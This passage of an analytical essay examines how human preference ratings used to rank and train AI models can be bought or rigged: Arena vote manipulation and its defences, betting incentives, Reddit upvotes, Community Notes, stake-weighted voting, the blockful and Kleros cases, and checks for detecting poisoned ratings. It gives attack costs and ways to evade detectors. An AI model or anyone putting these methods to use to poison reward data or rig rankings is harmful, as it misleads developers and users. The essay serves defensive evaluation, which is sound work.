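total cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × cost per action + $440

If Arena limited each account to 100 questions, an attacker would need 450 accounts to move a model from second place to first. If it ignored votes on questions that had been used before, the attacker would have to train the program on a new question for each vote, at about $2.20 per question, or $99,000 for 45,000 questions. This defence fails if the attacker can recognise the model's answers to any question, for example because the model's maker has hidden a watermark in them.

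Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues' test caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Arena could catch the second group by publishing slightly wrong scores and looking for users whose votes match the errors, but this would make the public ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried three defences:

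- **Suspending repetitive voters.** Blocking people who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attack that abstained whenever the target was absent. An attacker can avoid this by varying the responses.
- **Flagging unusual voters.** This caught one version of their stronger attack until the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
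- **Discarding surprising votes.** When they ignored any vote against a model with a predicted chance of winning above 70%, the stronger attacks still gained six or seven places.

The last defence also damages honest data. If A truly beats B 80% of the time, the filter discards every honest vote for B, so A appears to win every time.

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers. Arena already used bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and another test for bots. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

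Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This may help too, because a rigger has to outweigh these extra votes from people who didn't visit in order to vote.

Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people and avoid detection altogether. If people would ask a question and vote as instructed for ten cents, 45,000 questions would cost $4,500. A defence aimed at bots would do nothing against these bought ratings.

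### Bets on the ranking

A company might pay that much for publicity, but now that people bet on Arena's rankings, someone with no connection to an AI company could also have a reason to rig them. Polymarket takes bets on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Another betting site, Kalshi, checks the ranking two hours earlier. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) shows a similar bet that settles weekly.

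DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that monthly trading in Polymarket's market on the best AI model was $36.3 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. These totals count a contract each time it changes hands, so they greatly overstate what someone who rigged the result could win.

Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a model comes first. A bettor buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000. If rigging raises the model's chance from 20% to 70%, the contracts are worth $35,000 on average, a gain of $25,000. That would cover a $4,500 attack but not a $99,000 one. Buying so many contracts might push up the price, which would reduce the profit.

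Scores can be close enough to tempt someone to manipulate them. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its sister model Argon by 11 points on Arena's scale, which means people would choose Carbon in about 51.6% of direct comparisons. Polymarket bettors had no reason to care which of the two was ahead, because both are Google's, but Kalshi's contracts name individual models, so the order could matter to its bettors.

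Betting on the ranking can be honest. Raab (2025) describes a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours by noticing that others were misreading a ranking site. But an anonymous person claimed to have made a similar amount by rigging Arena's votes and betting on the result. Arena replied that it filters out such votes, and outsiders can't tell who was right.

Stronger evidence comes from other sites. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* recounts how a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026, when Kalshi was taking bets on whether its singer would reach number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has proved that a bettor bought the streams. Castle benefits from this kind of story because it sells protection against bots, but *Hacking Polymarket* (Schneier,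 2026) also describes tampering, though of a cruder kind. Gamblers used hair dryers on weather sensors to win bets on the temperature.

The Spotify case shows why removing fake votes later may not be enough. A bettor only needs the fake votes to count until the betting site checks the ranking. Developers who collect ratings for training can clean the data before using it, as long as they don't have to pay anyone before then.

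### What happened to Yupp

Arena doesn't pay its voters, because it thinks money would attract people who don't care about the answers, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview. At the time, Arena was looking for a way to reward voters without distorting the ranking, but hadn't introduced one.

Yupp, a rival that launched in June 2025, did pay users for feedback. They compared answers from several models and earned credits, which they could spend on more chats. Better feedback earned more credits (Make Tech Easier's *Yupp Try AI Models for Free*). YesPress reports that Yupp also used a crypto network to pay people around the world.

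Yupp raised $33 million and signed up 1.3 million users, but it announced its closure on 31 March 2026. Its founders said too few people needed the product, partly because AI models had improved quickly (TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*). Failory's *Paid to Use AI* adds that AI companies were buying data from experts instead of ratings from the public.

Yupp's failure suggests that paid public ratings may be worth less than they cost. Reppo could have the same problem, since it also hopes to sell the public's judgments to AI developers. Neither explanation for Yupp's failure mentions fraud, so the failure doesn't show that such ratings are easy to corrupt.

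### Upvotes as preference ratings

Some developers avoid paying anyone by using votes that people have already cast for other reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. It labels a comment as the better one if it has the higher score even though its author posted it later, when there was less time to collect votes. A popular dataset from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gives most answers the score

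log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number

and adds a point if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. An answer with no upvotes scores 0 and one with a single upvote scores 1, so one bought vote can decide which of two little-read answers counts as better.

People do sell such votes. In *How We Bought Reddit for $200* (2016), Forbes contributor Jay McGregor described using paid votes to push fake news stories to the top of large Reddit forums. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. Some of these may not have been bought, and the figure excludes fake votes that Reddit missed. Scores copied before Reddit removed the fake votes still include them.

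Sellers on Reddit probably wanted readers' attention and weren't thinking about AI training. That makes the damage less focused, but advertisers would still be overrepresented among the buyers, and a reward model could learn to prefer comments that read like theirs.

### Community Notes and agreement across groups

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name. It fits this formula to all the ratings:

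predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X estimates each rater's viewpoint from the notes they have liked and disliked, rather than asking about their politics. The fitting procedure penalises high helpfulness scores more strongly than large slants. So if only one side likes a note, most of its support counts as slant, and X doesn't show the note.

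A simplified version shows what this would do for preference ratings. Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. Each camp's score for an answer, A, runs from −1 if everyone in the camp chooses B to +1 if everyone chooses A, and the shared score is the average of the two camps:

| | Camp of 900 | Camp of 100 | Ordinary vote for A | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 90% choose A | 10% choose A | 82% | 0 |
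| Second pair | 70% choose A | 70% choose A | 70% | 0.4 |

An ordinary vote favours A more strongly in the first pair, but the shared score favours it only in the second. If A's supporters bring in another 1,000 people from the larger camp, A's share of the ordinary vote in the first pair rises to 91%, but its shared score rises only to 0.05. A one-sided campaign becomes expensive because adding people from one camp raises the shared score so little.

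A buyer who understands the formula can do much better by buying raters in the smaller camp. If 40 of them switch to A, that camp splits evenly and the shared score reaches 0.4. The buyer could also create fake members of that camp by having new accounts rate like its real members for a few months. X requires a phone number and some history before people can take part, which slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

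Blocking a note is also easier than getting one shown. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Honest disagreement also keeps helpful notes from being shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that has often criticised X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of those posts, X didn't show the notes to all users.

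X publishes its code and its raters' pseudonymous ratings, so outsiders can check the results. A rater who sells a rating could use the same data to prove to the buyer that they submitted it.

When used for training data, the method also needs many ratings from the same people on the same items, but developers often collect only one rating per pair. It also discards preferences that differ for good reasons. If one camp wants short answers and the other wants long ones, the shared score is close to zero and the model learns neither preference.

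### How the pools compare

| | Hired raters | Open voting | Agreement across groups | Stake-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | People the vendor accepts | Anyone | Volunteers with an established account | Anyone who buys tokens, unless the owner restricts entry |
| Who can be dismissed | Known workers, unless they sold their accounts | Accounts, which are easy to replace | Accounts, which take time to replace | Accounts, but the same money can return |
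| What a result costs | Enough to outweigh the wages at risk, or a bribe to one manager | About $440 without defences in the Arena simulations, and far more with them | Support from both sides, though blocking is cheaper | As little as 0.15% of the stake behind the votes, if they are for rent |
| Whose views count | People the developer chose | Whoever turns up | Those that opposing groups share | Mostly those of large holders |
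| Trust in the operator | High | High | Lower if the code and ratings are public | Lower if the count is public |

Open voting isn't necessarily more representative than hiring raters. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, rated AI-written text very differently from school teachers. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it blames on voters who prefer impressive formatting to correct answers. Surge sells the work of hired raters, so it has a reason to criticise free ones. Its figure is also suspiciously high, since coin tosses would differ from about half of the votes. But the complaint is plausible, because visitors to Arena have no duty to check anything.

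Supporters of open or token-based voting object that a closed pool only moves the power to buy results to whoever hires the raters. The employer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and can drop those who give unwelcome answers without anyone outside knowing. A developer that does this for its own model is specifying the ratings it wants, as in the earlier example of instructions that favour its products. The objection is much stronger when the ratings decide who wins a prize, or when an outsider controls the vendor.

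Control of a vendor can change suddenly. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which was collecting data for several of Meta's rivals. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale. The main worry was that Meta might learn about its rivals' research. Nobody showed that Scale had altered any ratings, but a part-owner with a competing model would have a motive to alter them.

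Open voting also leaves the operator with power over the results. Arena's operators decide which votes to discard and how often each model appears, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. Its policy also lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private. If ten equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. To address this, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

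A developer that hires raters can limit its dependence on any one vendor by sending the same comparisons to two of them. Suppose each vendor supplies 1,000 ratings, and 70% of one vendor's raters prefer a certain accounting program but only 50% of the other's do. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The vendors may have recruited different kinds of people, but the developer would know which ratings to investigate.

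## Testing a rating scheme before training on it

A developer can look for most of these weaknesses before paying for a full dataset. The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, so a scheme that fails early needn't go through the rest:

1. Write down what would make a rating correct, and whether anyone will ever find out.
2. Measure how concentrated the weights are.
3. Calculate the cost to flip one pair of answers, and then a whole topic.
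4. Estimate what those results would be worth to a buyer.
5. Try to buy some ratings, with the operator's permission.
6. Have an equally weighted pool rate some of the same pairs, and compare.
7. Train a small model on each set of ratings, and test both on other people's judgments.

### What would make a rating correct

No later event can settle some comparisons, such as the choice between a short answer and a long one. A rating of such a comparison can be right only if it matches what the model's users prefer, so the developer should ask why ratings from raters with larger stakes count for more.

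Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. In 2018, Kleros, a service that settles disputes by jury, ran an experiment called Doges on Trial. People submitted pictures of Doge, a Shiba Inu dog from a meme, for inclusion on a list. Kleros drew jurors at random, with each person's chance of selection proportional to the tokens they had staked, and paid jurors for voting with the final majority. Eleven pictures showed both a dog and a cat. The instructions asked only whether a picture showed a Doge, so the cat shouldn't have mattered. Kleros reports that only two of these pictures got onto the list, both early on, and that jurors became less willing to accept them over time. Jurors who are paid to agree can settle on a rule such as rejecting pictures with cats, even if the rule is wrong.

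### One budget, two pools

A developer should measure concentration among the votes cast on each topic, because platform-wide totals can hide a large holder who votes mainly on one subject. Participation also varies between sessions. Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports that 49 addresses staked tokens over 22 sessions of the Kleros experiment, but the median session had only 18.5, and the largest staker typically held 32% of the stake.

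Suppose a developer has $20,000 to spend on rating 1,000 pairs of answers. In 100 of the pairs, answer B recommends a certain accounting program and answer A recommends a rival. The figures in this example are invented, except for the rates for buying stake-weighted votes.

The developer could pay a stake-weighted crowd 50 cents per rating, which buys 40 ratings of each pair. The same 40 people rate every pair and have staked $200,000 in total. One holds 30% of the stake, four hold 10% each, and the other 35 share the rest equally. Alternatively, the developer could spend $2,000 screening 100 raters and then pay them $2 per rating, which buys nine ratings of each pair.

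In both pools, A leads by two to one on the accounting pairs. A hired rater will sell a verdict for $10 because they expect to earn another $200 and think they have a 5% chance of being dismissed if they sell. Stake-weighted votes cost 0.15% of the stake behind them if a service like LobbyFi has enough to rent. If the buyer has to get A's backers to switch, the price is 1.7% of the stake, which is the rate Frax paid.

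| | Stake-weighted crowd | Screened equal pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings obtained | 40,000 | 9,000 |
| Effective number of raters per pair | 7.5 | 9 |
| Cost to flip one pair | $100 to $570 | $20 |
| Cost to flip all 100 accounting pairs | $100 to $570 | $2,000 |

If all raters are equally good and make independent errors, the crowd is slightly less accurate even though it supplies more than four times as many ratings.

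Flipping a single pair costs less in the hired pool if the buyer can find out who is rating it. Flipping the whole topic costs much less in the stake-weighted crowd, because rented stake counts on every pair in the round, while the buyer has to pay hired raters for two verdicts on each of 100 pairs. If holders have to divide their voting power among the pairs, renting enough stake to flip one pair costs about 10 cents, and flipping all 100 costs about $10. In the hired pool, a manager who can change the records might sell the results for the whole topic for less than $2,000.

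Suppose 6,000 people a month ask the trained model about accounting software, and the purchase raises the share of answers that recommend the program from a third to a half. If one in 100 of the 1,000 extra recommendations leads to a sale, and each sale earns $100, the program's maker gains $1,000 a month. It would recover $100 in three days and $2,000 in two months, so neither pool is safe from this buyer. If the AI developer plans to use the model for a year, each of the 200 verdicts would have to cost more than $60 to make the purchase unprofitable.

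Collecting more ratings makes a scheme harder to rig, but only in proportion to the number collected. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated rigging on data from Arena and found that the amount of rigging needed to move a model up the ranking grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset.

### blockful's purchase on Arbitrum

These calculations depend on guesses about who would sell, so a developer should also try to buy ratings. The closest precedent comes from autumn 2025, when Arbitrum's voters were choosing six of the 12 members of its Security Council. The council can make emergency changes to the network if nine members sign, so four corrupt members could block such a change.

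One of the candidates, the security firm blockful, bought votes from LobbyFi. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm revealed the purchase and promised to resign if it won. A commenter gave the price as 1.4 ETH, then worth less than $7,000, and blockful didn't dispute it. The announcement doesn't give the number of votes bought.

According to Entropy, delegates who had been saving their votes then used them to push blockful out of the top six, and it wasn't elected. But they knew about the purchase only because blockful had told them, so a buyer who kept it secret might have won the seat. blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take 30 million ARB, worth about $8.5 million. That is the price of buying the tokens, and renting their votes could cost far less.

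Several voters praised the test, and one wanted blockful to keep the seat. The contributor dzack23 objected that a winner who resigned would leave the council short of a member or force it to replace one, an unnecessary risk for a body that protects so much money. Entropy accused blockful of creating the danger it wanted a mandate to study. blockful replied that it had warned the Arbitrum Foundation months earlier, failed to get a grant, and received no answer from Entropy.

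blockful deserves credit for disclosing the purchase, and its earlier warnings had led nowhere. But it experimented on a live election without the voters' permission, and it stood to gain a seat or at least publicity. Fleisig and colleagues, by contrast, decided on ethical grounds not to try to move live rankings. A mock election would have been safer, though LobbyFi might have charged a different price for it.

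In March 2026, blockful cited the test when it ran for the council again. *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (Rabbit, 2026) lists the six winners, who include dzack23 but not blockful.

AGV, Arbitrum's gaming fund, proposed that if a candidate for its 2026 council would have lost without votes from a vote-buying platform, token holders would vote again on whether to confirm them. A rating platform could similarly have new raters judge any pair whose result depended on bought votes, but this would only work for purchases that someone discovers.

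The operator of a rating platform can authorise a safer test than blockful's. Raters agree at sign-up that such tests may happen. The tester gets a fixed budget and a batch of pairs that the developer won't train on. They make offers wherever a real buyer would and keep a sealed list of purchases. Afterwards, the operator checks the list against its own alarms and reimburses honest raters for any pay they lost. The test measures the price per verdict, how many sellers delivered the verdicts they sold, how many raters reported the offer and how many purchases the operator missed.

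### The Kleros bounty

Kleros invited outsiders to break its scheme by offering 2 ETH and a digital collectible to anyone who got a picture of a cat onto its list of Doges. It later raised the reward to 50 ETH, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*. Submitters deposited 0.06 ETH per picture. If nobody challenged a picture within 24 hours, it joined the list. If someone did, a small jury decided, and people could appeal to larger juries up to five times.

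Some attackers offered P + epsilon bribes, which they would owe only if they lost, and used automatic contracts to guarantee payment. Of the 163 votes jurors cast in rounds where they could count on such an offer, only 33 (20%) favored the attacker. In the final round of the longest dispute, the attacker lost by 98 votes to 24. Kleros suggests that jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, found the bribe too complicated or thought it too small.

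This is encouraging, but most of the pictures were easy to judge, and 155 of the 189 jury votes were unanimous. Raters are often much more evenly split when they rate preferences. If honest raters favored A over B by 60 to 40, and 20% of all raters took a bribe to choose B, B would win with 52% of the vote.

By February 2019, one picture that was indisputably of a cat had reached the list because nobody challenged it. Checking pictures took time, and challengers earned money only from bad ones, so they had less reason to check when people submitted fewer cats. A test of a rating platform should therefore include pairs that few people bother to rate.

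Another unchallenged picture led to an argument over the reward. A user called Ricky submitted a picture of an animal in the snow, taken from an angle that made it hard to identify, and later produced other photos to show that it was a cat. Kleros refused to pay because its rules required a picture to "clearly display" a cat. Both sides agreed to let Kleros's jurors decide, and Kleros reports that the jurors rejected his claim. LexDAO argues that the rule excluded animals that were hard to see, not ones that were hard to identify. It adds that jurors had to hold Kleros's token and so had an interest in the result. Anyone who offers such a bounty should define success precisely and name an outside judge in advance.

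### Comparing the two sets of ratings

The developer can next have a screened, equally weighted pool rate a random sample of the same pairs, plus extra pairs on topics where someone could profit from the ratings. Suppose the stake-weighted crowd chooses the accounting program half the time and the equally weighted pool chooses it a third of the time. If the crowd also prefers well-known brands of other products, the difference most likely reflects taste. If the pools differ only on this program, the developer should look at who cast the votes.

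The two sets of ratings can also agree on every pair and still mislead if someone has influenced which questions people ask. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, a model could rise up to 15 places when its supporters added questions that suited it, even though every vote was honest. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when they added questions in Hungarian. Giving each type of question a fixed share of the weight limits this effect.

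### Signs of purchase and their false alarms

A suspicious pattern is a reason to investigate, but it is rarely proof. One test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* flags a voter if fewer than 1% of honest voters would have a record that unusual. Suppose 50 of 10,000 raters sell their ratings and such a test catches 40 of them. It will also flag about 100 honest raters, so most of the raters it flags will be honest.

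Payments made before votes exposed many of the vote sales on Steemit, but a payment can also be a tip, a wage or a share of a restaurant bill. Equal payments to many raters just before they all vote the same way are more suspicious, though they could also come from an employer paying wages.

Raters who agree only on one vendor's products may have sold their ratings, or they may all be accountants who use that vendor's software. Checking more vendors also produces more false alarms. With 200 vendors and a 1% threshold for each, an honest rater who rates them all will be flagged twice on average. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for people whose votes always help one model, since honest votes on other models should sometimes hurt it. A buyer can hide this pattern by spreading the purchased votes across a group of raters.

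Someone who judges 600 words in ten seconds can't have read them all, but may not have needed to if one answer began with an obvious mistake. People also speed up with practice, as fact-checkers did in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). A bribed rater can avoid looking rushed by waiting before clicking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), accurate and inaccurate annotations both took 55 seconds on average, although people who spent longer tended to be more accurate.

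Accounts that share an internet address may belong to one person or to a couple. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes two pairs of participants who shared an address, as well as records that were completed quickly or scored poorly on a bot check. The researchers read the answers, judged them genuine and kept all of these records.

Low agreement with other raters is better evidence of carelessness than of bribery. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers found workers who were labelling Reddit posts without reading them. The researchers removed the workers with the lowest scores and had others relabel the posts, which raised agreement from 0.746 to 0.866 in one batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another. If they hadn't also inspected the work by hand, the increase would prove little, because removing people who disagree nearly always raises agreement.

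Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* shows how to calculate what honest voting would look like before accusing anyone. Jurors could see earlier votes, so Kleros checked whether late voters copied them. Copying would have left few votes for the losing side after the result was settled. Jurors cast eleven such votes, compared with about 13 expected if the votes had come in random order. A difference like that arises by chance about 32% of the time, so it was no evidence of copying.

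### Training two small models

The developer can now train two small reward models on the same pairs, one with the stake-weighted ratings and the other with those from the equal pool. The test should use a separate set of answers, judged by people who resemble the model's users and belong to neither pool. The questions should also be new, as in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that uses unseen questions from people rather than questions from popular tests.

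*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) made a similar comparison of public datasets. A reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes averaged 61.7 across seven tests, while one trained on a dataset made for the open model OLMo 2 averaged 69.4. But the datasets contain different questions and answers, so the gap doesn't show that Arena's voters are worse raters.

Overall accuracy can easily fail to reveal bought ratings. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the typical random error is 1.4 percentage points, and a preference for one accounting program might change accuracy by less than that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration (whether answers given a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time) and the behaviour that results from training. The developer could use each reward model to train a small language model, ask both for accounting advice, and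 count how often each recommends the program.

The developer can check whether this test would detect a purchase by simulating one. They could copy the equal pool's data, switch two of the nine verdicts on each accounting pair from A to B, and train a third model on the result. If that model recommends the program no more often than the others, the test is too weak to rule out a purchase in the stake-weighted ratings.
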